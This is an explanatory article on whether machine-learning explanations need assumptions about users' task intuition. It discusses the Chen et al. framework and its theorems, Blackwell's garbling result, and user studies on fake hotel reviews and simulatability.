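# Whether explanations of machine learning models require assumptions about human intuition

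## What explanations are meant to teach, and what counts as intuition

In machine learning, an explanation is information that helps a person understand why a model produced a particular output, or how it produces outputs in general. Developers use explanations to look for faults in a model. Doctors, judges and loan officers may use them to decide whether to accept a prediction. The field that builds and tests explanation methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. One open question in the field is how much an explanation can achieve by itself, and how much depends on what its reader already knows. Much of the formal work on that question concerns classifiers, models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories.

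### Explaining a classifier of hotel reviews

One well-studied classification task is to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) compared 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels with 400 fakes by crowdworkers, who were paid a dollar per review. Each worker had to imagine working in the hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a convincing customer review. One of the fakes begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary." Because the researchers had commissioned these reviews, they knew they were fake, and such knowledge is rare in research on lying. They were less sure that the TripAdvisor reviews were genuine, so they excluded those by first-time reviewers to lower the risk of spam.

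Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, trained a simple classifier on a later version of the data, with 800 reviews of each kind. It is a linear model. Every word has a weight, positive for one category and negative for the other, and the prediction is the sign of a sum:

ŷ = sign(w · x + b)

Here x represents the words in the review, w contains their weights, and b is a constant. The classifier was right on 87% of the reviews that Lai and Tan had kept out of training.

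Researchers have several ways of explaining such a prediction to a person:

- **Feature importance** gives each feature, here each word, a score for how much it mattered, often in the form of highlighted text. In a linear model the weights supply the scores directly. For more complicated models, a method such as LIME fits a small linear model that imitates the complicated one around a single input, and uses the small model's weights instead.
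- **Similar examples** are cases from the training data that resemble the one at hand. Lai and Tan showed people the most similar fake review and the most similar genuine one.
- **Counterfactuals** are altered inputs that would have received a different prediction, for instance the same review with a street name in place of "Chicago", if that change is enough to flip the answer.
- **Rules** summarise part of the model's behaviour as conditions: if a review has these words and lacks those, the model predicts "fake".
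- **Written reasons** are sentences in ordinary language, which either an expert or a model composes.

Even a plain highlight can be hard to use. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, report that the word "Chicago" is strongly associated with fake hotel reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city where a real guest would name specific places. Someone who sees the word in red without knowing this could learn something about the classifier, learn something about fake reviews, or suspect that the classifier has made a mistake. A study that counts any of these different lessons simply as "understanding" will be hard to interpret.

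### Two boundaries and the errors between them

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) defined a separate target for each thing an explanation is meant to teach. Each target is a function of an input X and exists whether or not anyone understands it.

- The **task decision boundary**, f, maps each input to its correct answer. For a hotel review, f(X) is "genuine" or "fake" according to who really wrote it.
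- The **model decision boundary**, g, maps each input to the model's prediction, right or wrong.
- **Model error**, z, equals 1 where f(X) ≠ g(X) and 0 everywhere else.

We can picture the reviews as points on a flat sheet. A dashed line, f, separates the fake reviews on its left from the genuine ones on its right. The classifier's own boundary is a solid line, g, which follows f only roughly. The classifier gets every review between the two lines wrong. For Lai and Tan's classifier, these are 13% of the test reviews.

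This account slightly oversimplifies the task. As Lai and Tan point out, someone could copy a genuine review word for word, and the copy would be deceptive. No rule based only on the text can classify both reviews correctly. Chen and colleagues present f, g and z as deterministic for readability but allow a probabilistic version, in which f gives the probability that a review with this text is fake.

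The framework uses fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ for a person's mental approximations of the functions f, g and z. It defines understanding f as having an fᴴ whose answers match those of f, and perfect understanding as 100% accuracy. This definition is narrow, since it leaves out whether the person could give a reason for an answer, but an experimenter can score it.

Which function matters depends on who is using the explanation. A doctor or a judge mostly wants a better fᴴ, since their job is to decide the case correctly. A defendant or a loan applicant may care more about g and z, because an appeal has to show what the model did and where it erred. Developers look for z so they can change g. Auditors want to know whether g and z comply with the law.

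### How studies measure understanding

Researchers usually measure how well a person understands the task decision boundary by decision accuracy. Participants see a case, the model's prediction and perhaps an explanation, then give their own final answer, and the experimenter counts how many answers are correct.

Experimenters measure how well people understand the model decision boundary by asking them to predict the model's output, for example after reading a defendant's profile. Success at this task is commonly called simulatability. Some studies instead ask what the model would do if one detail of the input changed, or which feature influences it most. Chen and colleagues treat these questions as coarser probes of the same function. The experimenter has to hide the model's prediction for the case being tested, since participants who see it can just repeat it.

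People's understanding of model error, z, is usually measured through reliance, or how far they follow the model. A person who understands z will agree with the model where it is right and disagree where it is wrong. When there are only two categories and the person can see the prediction, understanding z for a case is equivalent to understanding the task for that case. For example, if the model predicts that a review is "fake" and the participant knows that the prediction is wrong, the review must be genuine.

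Greater agreement with a model doesn't show that people are judging its predictions better, though. In Lai and Tan's study, participants scored 51.1% unaided, which is about chance, 61.9% when they saw the classifier's prediction, and 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap shading the ten most heavily weighted words. Participants with the heatmap followed 78.7% of the predictions. Because the classifier was 87% accurate, a person who followed 78.7% of its predictions at random, without reading the reviews, would score 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13, or about 71%. Agreement alone would therefore produce nearly all of the heatmap group's accuracy. Shading randomly chosen words also raised agreement, to 73.4%.

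The gap between how often people agree with correct predictions and how often they agree with incorrect ones is relevant to model error. Lai and Tan found that people followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones in all five conditions that displayed a prediction. The difference was statistically significant in only two of those conditions, and it was not significant in the condition with the real heatmap.

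Chen and colleagues sorted existing user studies of explanations by which of f, g and z they measured. The text gives the number of papers as 32, but the table lists 35, in 23 of which participants saw the prediction. The survey covers only quantitative measures of behaviour and omits how useful people say an explanation is and how much mental effort it takes. A workshop abstract of *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* described the three functions as covering "all" existing quantitative measures, but the full paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, says "most".

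### Task intuition

The remaining part of the framework is what Chen and colleagues call task-specific human intuition, written H and shortened here to "task intuition". It is whatever a person already knows or believes that bears on the task. A radiologist looking for prostate cancer knows where the prostate is and that tumours tend to show up dark. Someone predicting reoffending may suppose that older people reoffend less. In judging whether a text is positive or negative, H includes the ability to understand the language.

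The definition does not require H to be correct. Earlier psychological studies had associated lying with fewer first-person words such as "I" and "my", supposedly because liars distance themselves from what they say. Ott and colleagues found that in hotel reviews, first-person singular words were instead among the strongest signs of a fake. They speculate that the writers were stressing their own presence to sound credible. A participant who knew the older findings would have had plenty of task intuition, but it would have misled them about these reviews.

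The paper uses "intuition" rather than "belief" or "prior". It rejects "belief" as too narrow because people do not typically count knowledge as belief. Many philosophers would dispute that, since the standard account treats knowledge as one kind of belief, but H has to cover a radiologist's training as well as a layperson's hunch. The paper rejects "prior", the statistical term for what somebody believes before seeing the evidence, because an explanation can itself bring an intuition to mind. For example, a person may have no opinion about whether hotel guests mention their spouses until they see the word "husband" highlighted.

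The definition of task intuition excludes general abilities. Reading a heatmap requires a person to tell dark blue from light blue and to know that darker means more important, but those abilities would be just as useful for loan applications or X-rays, so they do not count. Neither does the general preference for short explanations over long ones, which designers of explanation methods already take into account. If general abilities counted, the question would be trivial, because nobody can use any display without some of them. Even with this exclusion, H is broad. Anyone who reads English has some of it for hotel reviews, so a person with no task intuition at all is an extreme case that is rare in practice.

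### Emulation tasks, discovery tasks and complementary performance

People have more task intuition for some tasks than for others. Lai and colleagues distinguished two uses of a model, emulating and discovering. In an **emulation task**, people already know the correct answers, and the model is meant to reproduce their judgement. Recognising objects in photographs is the standard example, and Chen and colleagues add sorting texts by topic and reading comprehension. In a **discovery task**, people do not fully know the answers, and the model may have picked up patterns they have missed.

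The source of the labels is a practical sign of whether a task is emulation or discovery. If the dataset's makers asked people what each picture shows, human judgement is the gold standard and the task is emulation. If the labels record something that happened in the world, such as whether a released defendant committed a crime or whether a reviewer ever stayed at the hotel, the task is usually discovery. Detecting fake reviews is clearly a discovery task. Ott and colleagues asked three students to judge 160 hotel reviews from their dataset, and the students got 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% right, while the best classifier got 89.8% right on the full set. One student called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake, when half were.

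In the formal framework, emulation means that fᴴ equals f on every input, which is an idealisation. Lai and colleagues describe emulation and discovery as "two ends of a continuum" and note that novices may make discoveries from a model that emulates experts. So where a task falls on the continuum depends on the people as well as the data. The same set of labelled scans could be an emulation task for radiologists and a discovery task for first-year students. Chen and colleagues leave the classification to whoever designs the study, which is a lot of discretion given how much of the later argument depends on it.

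The purpose of an explanation depends on the task. When people know the right answers, they can use an explanation to debug a model before it runs unsupervised. The aim is more ambitious on a discovery task, where the hope is that people will learn something from the model's patterns, or catch its mistakes, and so make better decisions than they would have alone.

The usual yardstick for that hope is **complementary performance**, in which a person with a model does better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) and *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) both state it in terms of loss, a measure of error on a given set of cases:

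L(team) < min{ L(human), L(model) }

The inequality is strict, so a team that only equals its better member does not qualify. In Lai and Tan's best condition, participants saw the prediction and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate. They scored 74.6%, far above the 51.1% they scored unaided but far below the classifier's accuracy, so there was no complementary performance. They would have scored higher by accepting every prediction. To beat such a classifier, a person has to overrule it on some of the 13% of reviews it gets wrong and mostly accept its predictions on the rest, which requires some understanding of z.

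### Where the question came from

Interest in what people bring to an explanation grew out of a complaint about the people who design explanations. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, warned of "inmates running the asylum". They took the phrase from a book on software design by Alan Cooper, who used it for programmers who build products to suit themselves. They checked 23 papers on a reading list compiled by the organisers of a workshop on explainable AI. They counted 17 as on topic, and one of these had built its method on findings from social science. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with no method to evaluate, and four of the other 14 used data from human behaviour in their evaluation. Miller and his colleagues call this tiny sample merely illustrative, and they did not demand a human study in every paper.

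Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, made the criticism more general, arguing that most work in the field relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. These are the designer's intuitions, whereas H in the later framework is what the reader of the explanation knows about the subject, such as hotels or tumours. One of Miller's findings from the social sciences, that explanation is social, connects the two. People fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes, while a highlighted word is the same for every reader.

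User studies gave inconsistent results. Lai and Tan found that explanations without predictions improved accuracy only slightly. Lai and colleagues tested tutorials and found that explanations from a simple model (86.3% accurate) helped people more than explanations from BERT, a more accurate neural network (90.9%). *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues as showing that explanations do not reliably improve team performance when the person and the model are about equally accurate.

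Later work did not resolve this. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, reported no benefit from explanations in fraud detection or in matching papers to peer reviewers. (This is Valerie Chen, not Chacha Chen, the first author of the framework.) *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature-based explanations made people rely too much on the model, while example-based ones helped them reach complementary performance. Lai and Tan had found the opposite order, with 72.5% accuracy for the heatmap and 69.7% for similar examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2022), which also used fake hotel reviews, observed that researchers had proposed hundreds of ways to attribute predictions to features but had seldom tested whether any improved understanding of the model.

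Chen and colleagues suspected that unstated differences in task intuition caused much of the disagreement. They claim that, without assumptions about people's task intuition, an explanation computed from the model alone can improve people's understanding of the model decision boundary, but not of the task decision boundary or model error beyond what the prediction already gives them. It follows that complementary performance on discovery tasks is impossible without such assumptions.

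## The argument that explanations alone cannot reveal right answers or model errors

Chen and colleagues support this claim with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps determine the second. One half of the diagram contains the case and the model, which would be the same if nobody observed them. The other half contains what a person thinks about them.

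### Building the diagram

For a single hotel review with text X, the functions f, g and z give the correct answer Y, the prediction Ŷ and the error Z.

The person's half begins with task intuition, H. It shapes the person's approximations fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, and applying these to the review produces three guesses: Yᴴ about the correct answer, Ŷᴴ about the prediction, and Zᴴ about whether the model is wrong. The connections are:

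- X → Ŷ, by way of g
- X - - Y, by way of f
- Y → Z ← Ŷ
- H and X → Yᴴ, Ŷᴴ and Zᴴ

The dashed line between X and Y has no arrowhead because the direction differs between tasks. Someone who writes a fake review decides to deceive before writing it, so Y comes first and shapes X. When annotators sort news articles by topic, X comes first. Dashed lines also connect the person's three guesses, which people can make in different orders. One reader may decide that a review is genuine and conclude that the model's "fake" label is a mistake. Another may start by distrusting the model and conclude that the review is genuine.

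The rule for reading such a diagram is **d-separation**, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. One variable can carry information about another only if an open path connects them, and fixing a variable in the middle of a path usually closes it. For example, a model's prediction and a judge's hunch about reoffending may agree across all defendants because both depend on age. Among 40-year-old defendants, age cannot produce any agreement.

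When two arrows meet at a variable, as they do at Z, the path through it stays closed until someone learns that variable's value. Once they know Z, they can infer Y from Ŷ.

In the basic diagram, only X connects the two halves, so once X and H are fixed, no open path runs from Y, Ŷ or Z to the person's guesses. Radiologists can still read scans better than chance because their training, which is part of H, matches f, but the basic diagram has no line for that match. Chen and colleagues want anyone who relies on such a line to add it to the diagram and justify it.

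They also introduced an operation called **show** to represent what a person gets to see. Applying show to the prediction draws an arrow from Ŷ to Ŷᴴ and deletes every other arrow into Ŷᴴ, so the person's guess about the prediction equals the prediction. Pearl's standard operation, do, sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts the arrows into it. Show can also add arrows and settle the direction of dashed lines. In an emulation task, people know the correct answer, so show applies to Y. There are four possible situations, depending on whether show applies to Y and whether it applies to Ŷ.

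| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Emulation task** | The person knows Y and guesses Ŷ and Z | The person knows Y, Ŷ and Z |
| **Discovery task** | The person guesses all three | The person knows Ŷ and guesses Y and Z |

Most studies of decision support fall in the bottom right cell. There, with two categories, a guess about Y determines the guess about Z and vice versa, so accuracy data can't show which guess people made first. A researcher who reports that an explanation improved decisions *because* people trusted the model more appropriately is therefore assuming an order, since the same data would also fit people learning about the task directly.

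### The two theorems and the corollary

In the diagram, the explanation, E, is computed from g, which matches how many methods work. LIME, counterfactuals and SHAP, another widely used method for scoring features, all draw on the model's own behaviour. So do gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Chen and colleagues don't connect E to H in the diagram because designers build in only general preferences and nothing specific to the task.

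**Theorem 1.** When a person does not see the prediction for a case, an explanation derived from g alone can improve their understanding of the model decision boundary, meaning it can raise the correlation between Ŷᴴ and Ŷ.

*Proof.* With X fixed and no explanation, no path connects Ŷ to Ŷᴴ. The model g determines both Ŷ and E, so showing E to the person opens a path from Ŷ through g and E to Ŷᴴ.

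An open path allows a correlation but doesn't guarantee one, which is why the claim uses the word "can". For the linear classifier from the previous section, the improvement is complete. If the explanation lists the constant b and the weight of every word in a review, anyone who can add gets the prediction from the sign of the total, even if they don't read English. Chen and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound for people who process the information rationally, and tests of simulatability measure how close real people come to it.

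**Theorem 2.** When a person sees the prediction for a case, an explanation derived only from g cannot improve their understanding of the task decision boundary or of model error beyond what the prediction gives them.

*Proof.* In an emulation task, the person knows Y, sees Ŷ, and finds Z by comparing the two, so E has nothing to improve. In a discovery task, E is independent of Y and Z given g and X, so it adds no information about them beyond what is in the model. By assumption, the model has no better estimate of Y than Ŷ. A person with no intuition about the task therefore does best to follow Ŷ, whether or not they see E.

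**Corollary.** Complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without assumptions about task intuition.

If there are two categories and the model is wrong with probability q on a group of cases, following it on that group gives an accuracy of 1 − q and overruling it gives q. Overruling therefore improves accuracy only if q is above one half. Someone who can't pick out such a group can at best equal the model, and complementary performance requires beating it. For a classifier that is 87% accurate, overruling a random tenth of its predictions lowers accuracy to 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.13, or 79.6%.

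Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The model labels a text "sports" and the explanation highlights "basketball". The alien can learn that this string of symbols pushes the model towards "sports", as Theorem 1 allows, but it can't tell whether the string should do so, and therefore can't use the highlight to catch an error. An English speaker who saw the same highlight in an article about a basketball manufacturer's bankruptcy might suspect that the model was wrong and the article belonged under business.

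The argument also accounts for why explanations seem to help developers debug a topic classifier. The developers already know f, the correct topic of each text. An explanation improves their understanding of g, and they can then find the model's errors by comparing g with f. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because their knowledge of f doesn't come from the explanation.

### How much the premises already contain

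The proof depends on three premises: the explanation comes from the model alone, the displayed label is the best prediction the model can give, and the analysis concerns one case at a time.

Several things that researchers call explanations don't satisfy the first premise, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to them. Lai and Tan's similar examples were reviews whose true category the researchers knew, so each one gave the reader a fact about f. A reason written by a human expert draws on what the expert knows about the task. In two of the studies surveyed by Chen and colleagues, the "explanations" include the model's accuracy, which nobody can calculate without the correct answers. Chen and colleagues describe reporting an error rate as a basic way to put z into an explanation, and they recommend doing so, for instance by telling people that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important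 feature.

The second premise contains most of the conclusion. Chen and colleagues assume that g has no information that could improve its own prediction for X. They add in a footnote that g cannot give a bad prediction while providing information through E that would directly improve it. Suppose g chooses between two labels and is scored by accuracy. If an explanation marked out a group of cases on which g was wrong more than half the time, g could have reversed its labels on that group and got more of them right, since the explanation came from g. The premise rules out any such improvement, and so already rules out any benefit to a person with no intuition of their own.

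This premise can fail in real systems. A review site might call a review "fake" only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.9, to avoid accusing honest guests. If most reviews that score 0.7 are also fake, the site labels them less accurately than the model's scores would allow. A reader who saw the score and knew what it meant could improve on the label without knowing anything about hotels.

The d-separation step contributes less than it seems to. Fixing g and X also fixes E, since E is computed from them, and a quantity that cannot vary is independent of everything. By the same reasoning, E would carry no information about Ŷ, which is fixed too. Theorem 1 avoids that result because its proof fixes only X and leaves g unknown. A person in a study doesn't have g in any usable form, and to the alien even X is a meaningless string. So showing that E adds nothing *given g and X* doesn't show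 that it adds nothing for a person who has only the label. The second premise fills part of this gap by guaranteeing that E would not change which label is the best choice, but it doesn't guarantee that the label conveys how likely the model is to be wrong.

The third premise matters most for emulation tasks. A developer who sees that one article has the wrong label knows everything about that case, so explanations have no role there under Theorem 2. But the developer mainly wants to know how far the bug extends. Chen and colleagues address this in an appendix on "global" understanding, where each prediction a person sees can update their intuitions before the next one. They conclude that g still limits what a person learns about f and z without assumptions about intuition.

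That limit is looser than their alien example suggests. They write that the alien "cannot achieve any improved understanding" of what makes a text belong to sports, but they define understanding f as giving answers that match f. If the model is 90% accurate, an alien who learned to imitate it perfectly would sort new texts with 90% accuracy, far better than when it started. Theorem 2 only rules out doing better than the model.

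The theory is also limited to classification. An article can have many acceptable summaries, so for a model that writes summaries it is unclear what f would be or what would count as an error. The paper leaves the definitions of the model decision boundary and model error for such tasks to future work.

### A rational agent gains nothing either

A later result reaches a similar conclusion about a very different decision-maker. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as a signal that someone receives before choosing an action. How good the action is depends on the true state of the world, such as whether a patient has a disease. Their ideal agent knows the full joint probability distribution of signals and states. After seeing a signal v, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Its average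 score is the rational-agent benchmark:

R(V) = Σᵥ p(v) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | v) u(a, s)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and u(a, s) is the value of taking that action in that state. Nobody who receives the same signals can score higher on average. In the notation used above, their Proposition 1 is:

R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation E has no value to this agent, because receiving it doesn't change the agent's best possible score. The agent can always ignore E, so receiving it can't lower that score. Nor can it raise the score, because E is a function of the features and the prediction, and the agent can work it out without being given it.

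Guo and colleagues prove this formally with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. It concerns **garbling**, which *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) describes as a random transformation that adds noise to a signal. A blurred copy of an X-ray is a garbling of the original. So is anything that someone could calculate from the original without further access to the truth. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, three conditions are equivalent:

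- The second signal is a garbling of the first.
- Every decision strategy available with the second signal is also available with the first.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the first signal, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever is at stake.

The features and prediction are a garbling of the features, prediction and explanation, since one can drop the explanation. The reverse also holds, since one can recompute the explanation from the features and prediction. So the two sets of information are equally good in every decision problem.

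The agent doesn't need the model's prediction either if it sees all of the model's inputs, because the prediction is then a function of information the agent already has, and R(X, Ŷ) = R(X). Such an agent judging hotel reviews would extract every clue in the text, so Lai and Tan's classifier would not help it. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation assumes those people are less than fully rational.

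The alien gains nothing from the highlighted word because it has no knowledge to check the word against. The word is redundant for the rational agent. We can't infer from either case how much ordinary readers gain, since they know something about hotels and overlook much of what is in a review.

### People in between

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly leave out psychological biases, such as difficulty with numbers, and that they don't consider how seeing a prediction might change a person's intuitions. Guo and colleagues devote an appendix to agents with limited capacities.

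Their "misinformed" agent works from a garbled version of the features. For example, a moderator who has ten seconds for a long review might take in about a third of it and miss information that the full text contains. A highlight can direct those ten seconds to the words that matter. In their terms, the relationship between the explanation and the correct answer may take less mental effort to use than the relationship between the raw features and the answer. They regard this as an unstated assumption behind giving people explanations.

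The same point weakens the claim that explanations are useless for single cases in emulation tasks. A lawyer can tell whether a lease allows subletting, so this is an emulation task for her. But if the lease is 40 pages long, she doesn't know the answer until she finds the clause. A model that answers "yes" and highlights a sentence on page 31 saves her an hour, and she can check the answer herself. Theorem 2 assumes she has the answer as soon as she has the document. She still needs to know what a subletting clause looks like, so her case doesn't support the idea that explanations work without task intuition.

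Guo and colleagues' "misoptimizing" agent has accurate beliefs but sometimes fails to pick the best action, perhaps because of limited time. An explanation can help this agent judge how far to rely on the model. If c is the probability that the prediction is correct, given the prediction and the explanation, the agent can give weight c to the prediction and weight 1 − c to its own unreliable choice. To estimate c from a set of feature scores, Guo and colleagues suggest checking how well the highlighted features match the ones the agent itself would use. This check depends entirely on what Chen and colleagues call task intuition, so an agent with wrong beliefs about the task will distrust the model on the wrong cases.

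The third agent is "uninformed". Much like the alien, it doesn't know how features or predictions relate to the truth, so it has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation could help this agent only by containing direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

For people who know something, extra information can also do harm. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, studied recommendations, without explanations, and divided their effect in two. The first part is the marginal value of the recommendation:

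v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

Here A is the AI's signal, H is everything the person knows about the case, and v is the most that a signal could reduce expected loss. The net benefit of assistance is the marginal value of A minus a penalty for the person's imperfect use of the recommendation. When the penalty is larger, assistance makes decisions worse.

The marginal value of the AI's evidence depends heavily on what evidence the person already has. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease, where neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough alone to justify treatment. Suppose that 1% of patients have the disease, that each source of evidence is 20 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, and that the two are independent given whether the patient is sick. One source raises the probability of disease to about 17%, and both together raise it to about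 80%. If treatment requires a probability of 50%, the AI's evidence changes the decision only when the doctor's evidence also points to the disease.

Amin and colleagues look most closely at the penalty from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of being ill, and a blood test raises the probability to 80%. An AI that has read the same test also reports 80%. A doctor who treats the AI's report as independent evidence will arrive at 94%, even though the report adds no new information. Amin and colleagues show that when the overlap in evidence is moderate, a weak AI can make such a doctor's decisions worse. When the overlap is high, an assisted doctor is never the best choice. The doctor should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong enough. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that information can't make decisions worse, provided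 people combine it correctly.

An explanation that pointed to the blood test could in principle prevent this mistake, because the doctor would see that the AI relied on evidence she already had. This benefit would come from an explanation computed from the model alone, but it would also depend on the doctor's medical knowledge, as Chen and colleagues would predict.

### A test case with model confidence

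Many classifiers output a confidence score with each prediction. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, calls it ironic that researchers often don't count measures of uncertainty as part of explainable AI. Chen and colleagues, however, count confidence as an explanation in ten of the 35 papers they survey, and in three of those it is the only explanation. So confidence is a fair test of Theorem 2.

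This test uses invented numbers, not figures from the papers. A model sorts cases into two categories. It is right on 95% of the cases in one half and 65% in the other, and each prediction comes with the accuracy for its half. The predictions go to the alien, who can't interpret the cases at all.

Without the confidence figures, the alien scores 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80 by following every label. With them, it should still follow every label, because even the less certain predictions are right more often than wrong. Its score therefore stays at 0.80, consistent with Theorem 2.

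Now add a third option. The alien may refer a case to a specialist, which is worth 0.75 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Without the confidence figures, every case looks 80% safe, so the alien never refers and scores 0.80. With them, it follows the labels marked 95% and refers the rest:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85

The alien still knows nothing about the task. Blackwell's theorem explains the gain. A label alone is a garbling of the label with its confidence figure, and nobody can recover the figure from the label, so the figure must be useful in some decision problem. It helps in deciding whether to refer, though not in choosing between two labels.

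The confidence figures improve the alien's understanding of model error if understanding is measured by correlation, but not if it is measured by accuracy. Suppose the alien flags every case with 65% confidence as a mistake. Its judgments about whether the model erred will be right in 65% of all cases, compared with 80% if it never flagged anything. But its flags will have a correlation of 0.375 with the model's errors, whereas flags based on the label alone would have a correlation of zero if errors are equally common under both labels. Chen and colleagues state Theorem 2 in terms of correlation but define perfect understanding as 100% accuracy.

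The example doesn't establish complementary performance. A rule that referred every case marked 65% would also score 0.85 without anyone reading the output, so the alien adds nothing to what the machine could do alone.

A defender of the theorem can reply that the confidence figures don't come from the model alone. A model's confidence can be 95% on cases where it is right only 70% of the time. Finding this out requires comparing the figures with correct answers, which are information about f. On this view, a confidence figure that people have reason to trust brings z into the explanation, as does the published error rate that Chen and colleagues recommend, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it.

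This reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to the labels. In the proof of Theorem 2, a person with no intuition follows the model's predictions, which is sensible only if the predictions are better than guesses. Guo and colleagues' uninformed agent has no reason to believe they are. In the invented example, somebody had to check the model against correct answers to learn that its labels are right 80% of the time. Getting the 95% and 65% figures requires the same kind of check on each half of the cases separately.

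## What people can learn about a model's behaviour without knowing the task

Under Theorem 1, the only use of explanations that requires no intuition about the task is helping people predict a model's output. The theorem doesn't establish how often explanations help with this. Experiments since 2020 have found clear gains on some tasks and none on others. A separate mathematical result shows that two popular explanation methods can leave people unable to predict how even small changes to an input will affect the output.

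### What the explanation has to provide

A test of simulatability must hide the model's prediction from participants and give them a faithful explanation. If a heatmap shades "husband" in a hotel review but the classifier ignores that word, a participant who studies the heatmap carefully will learn to predict the classifier's output from a word that doesn't affect it.

A faithful explanation can still teach people nothing beyond the case it explains. Theorem 1 concerns a single case and its explanation, so an "explanation" consisting only of the word "fake" would satisfy it. The reader would predict the label for that review without error but learn nothing about the next one. To be useful later, an explanation needs to contain information about other inputs. This is easy for Lai and Tan's linear classifier, where a word has the same weight in every review. In a neural network, a word's effect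 can depend on the words around it, so a score that is accurate for one review may be wrong for another.

People also have to be able to use the explanation they are given. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for readers who process information rationally. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off for real readers between how faithful an explanation is and how easy it is to use. A full list of a neural network's parameters would be entirely faithful, but nobody could predict anything from it. A simple rule is easier to apply but may misdescribe the model.

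### Testing whether people can predict a model

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed showing people an input with its explanation and asking them what the model would output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanation methods make this test trivial by giving away the answer. LIME, for instance, supplies a predicted probability along with its feature weights. Researchers call this problem label leakage. Colin and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary method that encodes only the prediction. People using it would get a perfect score without learning how the model works.

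*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that written reasons easily give away the model's answer. For example, "the reviewer never names a street" makes little sense except as a reason for calling a review "fake". Highlights can also give away the answer if their colours show which category each word supports.

Hase and Bansal used two tests that avoid the problem. The first, forward simulation, has four stages:

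1. Participants study 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs a second time, without explanations of those inputs.

In the second test, counterfactual simulation, participants see an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predict the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The explanation can stay on the screen because it explains the original prediction, which they already know.

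Hase and Bansal also had to stop participants from succeeding through task intuition. One of their models classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative with 80.9% accuracy, so someone who judged every excerpt correctly while ignoring the model would correctly predict its output about 81% of the time. To reduce that strategy to chance, Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. In the counterfactual test, the altered input got the same prediction as the original half the time, so repeating the original prediction also did no better than chance.

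The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with the film reviews and others with census records, where the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, they predicted 62.7% of the outputs for reviews and 70.7% for census records. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found two clear improvements:

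- LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20.
- Explanations that showed the most similar of a small set of typical cases raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18.

These are weak results. The paper reports 20 overlapping comparisons, and if explanations had no effect, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hase and Bansal advise caution because their intervals are wide, and they note that the study may have failed to detect that some methods helped. They also found no evidence that participants predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly.

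One example shows how an explanation of one input can fail to apply to another. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor, a method that produces rules, gave one condition for this prediction, which was that the text contained the word "bittersweet". An altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others, and the model classified it as negative. The rule applied only to texts containing "bittersweet", so participants could not use it to predict what the model would do without that word.

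### Separate groups and new images

Colin and colleagues objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They instead assigned each participant to a single condition. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after screening, analysed responses from about 240 for each of three image tasks.

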